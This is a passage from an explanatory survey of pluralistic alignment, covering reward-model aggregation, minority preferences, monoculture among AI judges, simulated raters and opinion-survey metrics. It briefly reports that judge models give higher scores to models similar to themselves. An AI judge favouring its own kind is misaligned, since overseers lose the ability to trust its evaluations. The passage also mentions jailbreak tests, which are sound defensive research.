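The problem also affects public rankings of models. Chatbot Arena fits the same formula to its visitors' votes, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the site's top-ranked model could be considerably less useful to the average visitor than another model on the list.

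Developers can repair some of these faults by changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can make the scores respect unanimous and majority preferences. However, this reweighting gives minorities no extra protection.

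### Separate scores for separate groups

Fitting a separate reward model for each group can keep minority views from being lost. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed how badly a single reward model can serve a minority. They trained one on the choices of two groups of users with different tastes, all simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. Its accuracy for that group fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

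Their remedy infers the groups from raters' choices, so no one has to label them. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. Optimisation then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest reward and improves the language model for that group. In the example with answers A and B, the language model would give A half the time whether the second group supplied 50% or 10% of the raters, because a group's size no longer affects its weight.

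In a test on Tulu2-7B, a small open model, MaxMin raised the win rate against the original model to 60% for one minority group, compared with 45% for a single reward trained on a ten-to-one mix of the two groups. However, the MaxMin model seems to have been trained on an equal mix. Compared with a single reward also trained on an equal mix, its win rate was 8 points higher for that group and 1 to 3 points higher for the five other groups. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged all the answers.

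Shirali and colleagues raise the deeper objection that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 1 to all of the second group's scores would fit its choices equally well, but the group would then look better off. Ignoring the KL penalty, the worst-off rule would then give A about 86% of the time instead of 50%. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this dependence on arbitrary constants, and they regard the plain average as the natural choice. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group therefore needs something beyond the comparison data to decide how one group's scores relate to another's.

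The worst-off rule can also give a very small group as much influence as a very large one. This may be right when the group faces serious harm, but it's hard to defend when the group merely has unusual tastes.

### Scoring an answer with a range

Another approach, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts an average score and a variance, and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible given both. A high variance suggests that people disagree about the answer or judge it by different standards.

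The method was tested on Anthropic's HH dataset, where some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. r² is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from hidden context. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when the two were combined. This drop revealed the conflict even though the model was not told which instruction each rater had followed.

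A developer can avoid divisive answers by rewarding each answer according to the low end of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of cases, and a distributional one that used the low end preferred it in 13%. The distributional model was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness, at 66% compared with 68%.

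Avoiding divisive answers makes sense for safety but works less well for questions of value, where it favours answers that offend nobody. The range also doesn't show who holds which view. If A and B were the only answers compared, the range couldn't distinguish the two opposed groups from a country of undecided people, because both produce a 50% split. The HH test was easier because it combined two explicit instructions across many prompts.

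### What a single model can achieve

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons, however many there are, are not enough to train one model on the average reward, but two judgments from the same person already help. If the same people compared A and B twice, members of the two opposed groups would repeat their choice 68% of the time, while undecided people would do so 50% of the time. A model can estimate this consistency from different pairs that the same person judged, so nobody has to repeat a comparison. Shirali and colleagues use the estimate to correct DPO, which brings the result closer to the average reward but not exactly to it.

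If every group judges every pair, training only on the pairs where all groups agree can recover their average reward exactly, because the odds of all groups choosing A rather than B depend on the sum of their rewards. In the two-group example, this would discard 68% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method that trains the model directly on the comparisons and reliably finds the right answer must discard every comparison on which groups disagree. This loses a lot of data, and in the toxicity experiment by Ali and colleagues, keeping only unanimous items worked worst. A more practical solution is to fit a reward model for each group and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires knowing each rater's group.

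No way of combining judgments, even a perfect average, lets a single model serve every group as well as a model that can identify each user's group. In the two-group example, the average reward is the same for A and B, so a single model that starts out equally likely to give either answer gives each group its preferred answer half the time. A model that could identify the user's group would give the preferred answer about 80% of the time.

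Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that adapts answers to the groups a user belongs to and extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group the developer has named, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The method needs more data as the smallest group's share of the population shrinks. It also needs each user's group memberships during both training and use, which people may not want to disclose.

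The remedies therefore differ in the information they need:

| Remedy | Information about raters | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | None | One per person is enough |
| Distributional reward model | None | One per person is enough |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Which judgments came from the same person | Several per person |
| Corrected DPO | Which judgments came from the same person | At least two per person |
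| Training on unanimous pairs | Each rater's group | One from every group on each pair |
| Average of group rewards | Each rater's group | Enough from each group to fit a reward model |
| Groupwise learning | Each rater's groups, and each user's | One per person, but more people if a group is small |

Public preference data often doesn't show where raters disagreed. Xu and colleagues point out that major datasets either have one rater per item or publish a single consensus label. HelpSteer2 at first included only the average of its raters' scores, but its creators later released the individual ratings. Private datasets may contain more detail, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that developers have not yet applied pluralistic or voting-based methods to widely available models.

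If a dataset records each rater's group, a developer can also correct a skewed sample by weighting. In the 90:10 sample, giving each judgment from the second group nine times the weight of one from the first restores the 50% split. But weighting reduces precision, so 1,000 weighted judgments from different people give an estimate only about as precise as 360 unweighted ones would.

None of these methods can recover the views of a group that is absent from the data. If every rater came from the first group, A would win 80% of comparisons and lead by 1.39. MaxMin-RLHF could not identify the second group, the predicted range of scores would reflect only disagreements within the first group, and there would be no judgments from the second group to weight.

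## What happens when a few models write the options and grade the answers

A view can be missing from preference data even when people who hold it took part, because raters can't choose a view that no candidate response expresses. AI feedback can narrow the data further by replacing many human judges with one or a few models. Using a few models to write the responses or to judge them can produce algorithmic monoculture, in which many systems behave alike because they share data, methods or components.

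Zhang and colleagues illustrate missing options with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If all four candidate responses are secular, a religious rater can still pick the kindest or the shortest. The data then include the rater's preference about tone or length but not about religion.

### What people preferred and what models wrote

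To find out how much people differ, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched its country on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four short answers. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. The other three took different positions on a question of values, one at each end and one in between.

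Most of the requests tested two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones (reason, individual choice, acceptance of social change). The second runs from survival values (priority on economic and physical security, along with low trust in outsiders) to self-expression values (such as tolerance, equality and political participation).

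A choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. In all five countries the scores centred on the middle, but many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Scores were much alike across the countries, so nationality predicted poorly which answers a person would choose.

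Twenty-one models then answered the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer shown to participants each answer fell on. In English, nearly all the models were, on average, both secular-rational and self-expressive. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model stressed inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

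Zhang and colleagues' main result is that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. They calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each of two dimensions, secular-rational values and self-expression values, and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. So the figure does not measure how many people would be happy with a model's answer.

People often liked the default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default usually resembled the secular-rational or self-expressive option, which gave that side two chances to be chosen. Including them moves people's scores towards self-expression, although a substantial group in every country stays on the survival side. So 41% probably understates how many people the models' usual answers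 suit.

The exclusion also leaves little data per person. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of requests, each participant answered about seven on each, and an American who often chose the default had about three usable choices left. An average of three choices varies a lot by chance, whereas each model's average covered about 20 requests per dimension. Some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models comes from this difference in sample size.

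The survey also could not detect a preference for an answer Llama never wrote. Llama wrote all four answers to each request, and the researchers selected and labelled three of them by hand. An earlier exploratory study, with about 200 people per country, let participants write their own answers, and the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions stood out there too. The GPT-4o judge added some error, agreeing with the hand labels in 80 to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the dimension.

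Two dimensions can't cover all human values, and everyday requests are a mild test of them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose broad dimensions to establish a negative result. A method of collecting preferences that misses differences this large is unlikely to capture subtler ones. That reasoning is sound, but a method that captures these two dimensions may still miss others.

### Training on answers that really differ

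Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling a model several times independently. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. Even at a temperature of 1, which is high for this purpose, only 15% of four-answer sets included a traditional answer and 30% included a survival-oriented one, averaged across models. Changing the temperature had no consistent effect, because more random wording does not necessarily express different values.

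Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which generating one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They do this simply by prompting one model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, so the model can make each answer differ from those it has already written. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer to 53%, although the prompt mentions neither. The models could evidently produce these views but seldom did so by default.

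Independent sampling is inefficient. If four independent answers include a traditional one 15% of the time, each has roughly a 4% chance of being traditional. A developer would need about 23 such answers to reach the 60% coverage that the new prompt achieved with four, and more if the chance is concentrated in a few requests. That is too many to expect a rater to read for every question.

To test what a model can learn from each kind of options, Zhang and colleagues compared three sets of candidate responses to the opening prompts from PRISM. Llama 3.3 wrote one set by independent sampling and another with the new prompt. The third was PRISM's original set, from 21 models. GPT-4o then acted as a rater who always prefers one value, for example by choosing the most traditional answer.

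They trained two Llama models on each set with three fine-tuning methods: imitating the preferred answers, DPO, and GRPO (reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt relative to each other). A fourth method put ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt instead of training the model. The win rate is how often GPT-4o judged that the adapted model expressed the intended value better than the original did, so 50% means no improvement. The table gives the range of win rates across the three fine-tuning methods and both models.

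| Value the model should learn | Llama, independent sampling | 21 models, independent sampling | Llama, asked for diverse values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |

With ordinary sampling, all four methods mostly failed to shift the models much. Adding models helped little, because the 21 models in PRISM tended to write the same kind of answer. A single model that was asked to vary its values produced more useful options than 21 models sampled independently.

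The paper summarises the fine-tuning results with the new prompt as about 70 to 90%, a range that fits the results for traditional and survival values well. The gains for secular-rational values were smaller, perhaps because the original models already leaned that way. Putting examples in the prompt worked less reliably than fine-tuning. With the diverse options, the smaller Llama won only 43% of comparisons for survival values, fewer than with PRISM's original options.

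A difference in training settings may exaggerate some of the GRPO results. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight of the KL penalty, λ, to stop models from collapsing into refusals. They often used a smaller λ with the diverse options, and a smaller λ lets a model change more. But the diverse options kept their advantage where λ was the same. With λ at 0.1, the smaller Llama won 83% of comparisons on traditional values after training on diverse options and 51% after training on Llama's ordinary ones.

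GPT-4o both labelled the preferences and graded the outcome. This is a reasonable way to test whether a given rater's preference can be learned from the options, even if the rater misjudges some answers, but it does not show that people would recognise the resulting model as reflecting their values. Human raters also weigh accuracy, tone and length in every choice, so values would be harder to learn from human feedback than from labels based on values alone.

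Community Alignment uses the new prompt to generate answers for human raters. In the first round of each conversation, raters chose among three Llama answers written to differ and one default answer. In later rounds, all four were written to differ. At least ten people judged the same options for 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where raters disagreed. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in words.

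The dataset is more varied in values, but its candidate responses all come from a single source. If Llama gives a poor version of some group's view, thousands of raters can only choose it or reject it. The instructions for generating the preset prompts also excluded politics and human rights, so direct questions about whether governments should moderate social media would come only from raters who raised the subject themselves.

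### One judge for many models

In AI feedback, a judge model produces labels in the same form as human preference data, so developers can use them to fit a reward model or run DPO.

In the earlier example of a country where two equal groups hold opposite views, a fair sample of raters splits evenly between answers A and B. A judge model that slightly favours A may pick it every time. If it does, the labels make the country look unanimous, and training pushes the new model towards A. Asking the judge the same question repeatedly, as with a single human rater, measures its preference more precisely but adds no information about anyone else's.

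One judge can influence many models if its labels become a shared dataset. UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023, was an early case. Various models wrote four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used these scores to train Zephyr-7B, one of the 21 models that PRISM's participants rated. Anyone who downloads the dataset can train on GPT-4's judgments without dealing with OpenAI. If ten developers do so, their models will share one judge, like those of the ten companies that bought ratings from the same contractor.

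Later developers reused the procedure as well as the data. In 2024, Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o judge answers to new prompts. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that its model Kimi K2 compares its own answers against written criteria when no program can check them. OLMo 3, also from 2025, learned partly from pairs of answers, one written by a large Qwen model and the other by a very small one. Its developers treated the large model's answer as the preferred one, so neither a person nor a judge model compared the answers in these pairs.

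Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses the company's constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. Similarly, a model can apply criteria people wrote when it scores answers with a professional's rubric. The model's own preferences matter less when the criteria are more precise, but a criterion such as "treats the user with respect" can be interpreted in many ways.

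Leading developers do not publish how much of their preference data comes from models, so outsiders cannot calculate how many judges supplied the preferences used to train today's chatbots. Openly published training recipes show only that model-generated preference data is common and that the same few model families recur as its source.

### How similar are the models?

One remedy is to use several models to write the options or judge them. This helps less the more often the models agree for shared reasons. For example, if five models' judgments had a pairwise correlation of 0.6, they would be about as informative as 1.5 independent judgments.

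In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure similarity in open-ended answers. They took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations, choosing ones with many possible good answers, and tested more than 70 models, reporting 25 in detail. Each model answered every request 50 times. Another model converted each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they have little in common.

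When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but they could not test either because of the companies' secrecy.

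These numbers look high partly because they are compared with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues, who gave this reference, say it is only a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a better comparison in the original models' answers and found pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, roughly the lower end of the range between different models. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style.

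Some convergence remains after this correction. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, about 61% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas. To measure convergence without embeddings, Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the original answers and in 81% of answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between answers from the same model was also still about 0.8, so the convergence persisted in later generations.

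Nobody knows whether people's answers would vary much more, and they might not, since the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers to three of the prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they did not use them as a comparison.

They also found that rewording the request helps. For example, telling the model to avoid what most language models would write lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. This partly supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that a prompt can widen the options, but a developer still has to check whether the new answers differ in values or mainly in wording.

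Other research compares the mistakes models make on questions with known answers. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time. If they actually agreed 91% of the time, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity would be 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Goel and colleagues found that judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. They also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

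Kim and colleagues (2025) found a compatible result across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Sharing a developer or an architecture increased the correlation, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A developer who adds a second judge model from another company therefore gets less independence than the number of companies suggests. Both studies concern questions with right answers, so we can only infer that judges agree as much about contested values.

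Jiang and colleagues examined judges on questions without a right answer. They collected 25 human judgments for each example and compared them with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The models' scores matched human ratings less well when people's preferences diverged, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. These cases matter most for pluralism, and a developer who checks a judge only against average human ratings could easily miss the problem.

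### Simulated raters

A developer can tell a judge model to answer as many different people rather than give its own preference. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) did this to build a test for pluralistic methods that researchers could repeat without recruiting people each time. They created 1,586 synthetic Americans from census records and added personality traits, values and habits, partly using GPT-4. They then took questions from PRISM and used GPT-4 to remove those unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868.

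For each synthetic person and question, GPT-4 first wrote an answer without seeing the person's profile, then saw the profile and rewrote the answer to suit that person. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the person would prefer the rewritten version, and produced 317,200 preference pairs this way. A model playing the person agreed 96% of the time. The profiles are varied, but GPT-4 wrote both answers in every pair and was also the evaluator. The 96% agreement therefore shows that its rewriting and judging are consistent with each other, but not that either reflects what real people prefer.

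Castricato and colleagues also compared the models with humans. They assigned each of 80 participants one of 20 profiles and asked them to choose answers as that person would. GPT-4's agreement with the participants, measured by Cohen's kappa, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the participants were imitating the profiles too. If a profile describes an elderly, religious farmer, GPT-4 and a young city-dweller may choose the same answer for him because they share a stereotype. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated feedback may not match real preferences and may reproduce stereotypes, and they offer the data as a testbed.

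A stronger test compares the simulation with the people it is supposed to represent. In such a test by AlKhamissi and colleagues, four models matched Egyptians' answers considerably less well than Americans'. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt profiles of Americans and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. The averages came close to those of a national election survey. But the simulated answers varied less than the real ones, the relationships between people's traits and their opinions often differed, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

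It is a serious problem for pluralistic alignment when simulated raters match a group's average opinion but vary too little. Suppose half of a group favours moderating social media and half opposes it, but a model gives every simulated member a lukewarm answer in between. The average is right, but no simulated member holds either of the group's actual positions. A method tested on these raters could wrongly seem to satisfy everyone.

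*Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When a model spoke as a member of a group, its answers were often closer to what outsiders imagine that group would say than to what members said, and they were less varied. This matters for PERSONA's human check because the participants were usually outsiders to the profiles they played.

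Simulations do better when they start from detailed information about real individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. It was 85% as accurate as the participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also differed less between racial and ideological groups than that of a model given only demographic descriptions. But this simulation required about 2,000 hours of interviews, and it can predict the answers only of people who agreed to be interviewed.

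## How representativeness is measured

Park and colleagues could check their simulated Americans against the real people they had interviewed. Any claim that a dataset or model is representative needs a similar comparison with people, and the result depends on what researchers compare and which reference population they use, both of which vary. They can examine the data suppliers, the raters, the reward model or the finished model, and finding that one is representative does not guarantee that the next one is.

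| Object of the test | Usual measure | Reference population |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Sum of squared shares | None |
| Raters | Comparison with a census or survey | The people the model should serve |
| Reward model | Distance between its scores and survey answers | People who answered the same questions |
| Finished model, for distributional pluralism | Distance between its answers and survey answers | People who answered the same questions |
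| Finished model, for steerable pluralism | Change in that distance when a prompt names a group | Members of that group |
| Finished model, for Overton pluralism | Share of people's viewpoints that an answer covers | People who state their views and judge the answer |

### Counting suppliers and describing raters

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each supplier's share and adding the squares. The sum is 1 for a single supplier and 0.1 for ten equal-sized ones. For three suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% of the work, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would be just as concentrated, here about 2.6.

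This index needs no reference population, so it is easy to apply, but it does not measure viewpoints. If all three vendors recruit the same people, the raters are no more varied than one vendor's would be. The result also depends on which level of the supply chain the analyst chooses. In the hypothetical country where ten companies buy ratings from one contractor, the index is 0.1 for the companies (if equal in size) and 1 for the contractor. Shares of revenue can also differ from shares of comparisons, because a lawyer's time costs more per hour than a general rater's.

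A developer can check the raters themselves by comparing them with a census or national survey that covers the people the model should serve. A match with the US census, for example, is no evidence that raters represent users in Jordan or India. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) examined an Anthropic model whose raters were mainly North Americans and roughly matched the US census. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

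Most comparisons between raters and a population use margins, the overall share of each trait taken separately. If half the raters are women and half are over 50, the group matches a country with the same two shares, even if every rater over 50 is a man. Checking combinations of traits would show that the group has no women over 50, but each combination contains fewer people.

Weighting corrects a skewed group at some cost in precision. If each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters, a standard formula expresses that cost as a smaller sample:

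equivalent unweighted sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Men make up 89% of OpenAssistant's annotators. For men to count for half, each man would need a weight of 0.56 and everyone else a weight of about 4.6. A thousand annotators weighted this way would give an estimate only about as precise as 390 unweighted ones would, and repeated judgments by the same people could reduce the effective sample size further.

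Weighting can't correct for a group with no raters. An analyst can merge the missing group with a similar one, such as people over 80 with people in their seventies, but this assumes both groups would have answered alike.

### Scoring answers against a survey

Researchers can compare a reward model or a finished model with people by asking it questions that people have already answered. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the OpinionQA dataset for this purpose. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers give the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token. They set aside the option of refusing to answer and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1.

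They then measure the Wasserstein distance, W, between the model's distribution and people's. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved multiplied by the number of steps along the scale. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for one question is

score = 1 − W/(N − 1)

and the final score is the average over all questions.

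Suppose 40% of people strongly favour moderating social media, 30% favour it, 20% oppose it and 10% strongly oppose it, while a model gives these options probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. On an ordered scale, W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals for people and for the model. After each of the first three options, the totals are 40%, 70% and 90% for people, and 10%, 30% and 60% for the model. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so W = 1. The model therefore scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67 out of a maximum of 1, even though it reverses the public's distribution of opinion.

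Durmus and colleagues used a different measure for GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey that allows comparisons by country. They took the average of the two distributions, M, and calculated

similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(model ‖ M) + ½ KL(people ‖ M))

The Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country strongly favours moderation, a model that always answers "favour" has a similarity of 0, the same as a model that always answers "strongly oppose". On OpinionQA's measure, which accounts for order, the two models would score 0.67 and 0. Jensen-Shannon similarity therefore suits options with no natural order, such as a list of national problems.

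The two measures can also rank models differently. The table shows scores for three hypothetical models against the same public, which splits 40, 30, 20 and 10%.

| Model's answers | OpinionQA score | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed: 10, 20, 30, 40% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Equal: 25% each | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Always the most popular option | 0.67 | 0.37 |

The model that gives every option the same probability does best on both measures, even though it has learned nothing. A model that always gives the public's most popular answer scores no better on OpinionQA than one that reverses public opinion. Scores are therefore hard to interpret unless a report also includes the scores of simple baselines like these.

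Small differences in calculation also change the similarity score. The similarities in the table use logarithms to base 2. With natural logarithms, the reversed model's similarity would be 0.67 instead of 0.61, and leaving out the square root (in base 2) would make it 0.85. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state both choices. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) states that its GlobalOpinionQA results are not comparable with others because it selected questions and obtained answers differently. One of its tests also left out all questions from the World Values Survey, because its simulated personas came from that survey and could have reproduced its answers.

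### Errors that an average hides

A model can match a population's overall answers and still be far off for every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equal-sized groups, one answering yes 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps their answers. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, is ½(|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6 for each group but 0 for the whole population, so an audit that reported only the overall figure would show a perfect match.

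The distance can also be small when a model leaves out a view entirely. If a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers and the model's split is 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

Breaking results down by group exposes such errors but adds uncertainty, because survey percentages are estimates. Suppose a group is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question and the survey reached 100 of its members. A model with exactly the right probabilities would still appear wrong by about four percentage points on average, so one model's lead of a point or two over another may be due to sampling error. Reporting the worst-served of 60 groups has a similar weakness, since that group may simply be a small one with a noisy estimate.

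### Which groups reward models favour

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) applied the OpinionQA method to seven open reward models. A reward model gives scores instead of choosing an option, so Elle had each model score every option for 493 survey questions and converted the scores into shares. An option's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores for that question.

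Overall agreement with people depended mainly on the model. Elle scored agreement by Jensen-Shannon similarity on questions drawn from PRISM, and agreement with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The order of demographic groups, from most to least closely matched, was more consistent across models. When Elle ranked the groups in OpinionQA this way for each reward model, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education levels and 0.30 for ethnic groups.

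The reward models agreed most closely with people from the American South who had less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high for agreement, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. This complicates the usual account that human feedback pulls models towards the views of educated, wealthy liberals. Santurkar and colleagues had found that pattern in finished models.

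It does not refute that account, because an agreement score combines the direction of a model's preferences with their strength. Suppose two reward models rank four options in the same order, one with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the other with 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their OpinionQA scores against the public in the worked example are 0.84 and 0.97. A developer could cancel this difference in scale during RLHF by halving the KL weight λ for the second model, so it need not affect the finished model. As with pretrained models, a reward model that scored all the options about equally would also come fairly close to any group whose members disagree a lot.

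Elle argues that the order matters most because training relies on relative rewards. But the agreement is only in how the models rank groups, and two reward models could rank the groups alike while favouring different answers. The seven models are also not independent, since three came from the OpenAssistant project. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024 and used one question format, so the pattern may not hold for newer reward models.

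Elle tried three ways of describing a group in the question: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and an earlier survey question with the group's answer filled in. Most reward models matched a group's opinions better without any of these.

Training may work better than prompting. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained for particular countries came closer to survey answers in Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada. But the comparison left out New Zealand and Israel because the original models had outperformed the new ones there, so it can't show how often the method fails.

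### Finished models from 2023 to 2026

The first results for finished models, now mainly of historical interest, came from Santurkar and colleagues, who tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On most topics, the models were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans were from each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. A small pretrained model called ada scored about 0.8 with every ideological group. Equal probabilities scored 0.83 in the worked example, so ada's higher scores may come more from spreading probability evenly across the answers than from capturing public opinion.

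In a more recent test, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) scored GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, at 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans. The partisan gap of 0.047 is much smaller than the model's distance from either party, so most of its shortfall has some other cause, such as putting too much probability on one option. The paper also found that fine-tuning on left-leaning material changed answers about gun policy, family and economic inequality, even when the material was about music, so a score applies only to the version of the model that was tested.

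Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of test on newer models in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B 101 questions based on the World Values Survey, covering 13 combinations of country and language. The models' default English answers differed from people's answers by 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

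Judging by the number of responses, each model gave one answer per question in each condition. A single answer cannot match a divided population. In the worked example, even the best single answer, "favour", is 0.27 away from the public. Much of the measured distance may come from using single answers, so the figures can't be compared with OpinionQA scores based on probabilities.

### Whether steering reaches its target

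To test steerable pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring

gain = D(default answers, group's answers) − D(steered answers, group's answers)

where D is any suitable distance. A positive gain means that steering brought the model closer to the group. Wedgwood and colleagues calculated this gain for four ways of asking. They put the question in a local language, added that the user came from the country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. All but the first of these named the country.

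| Model | Local language | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
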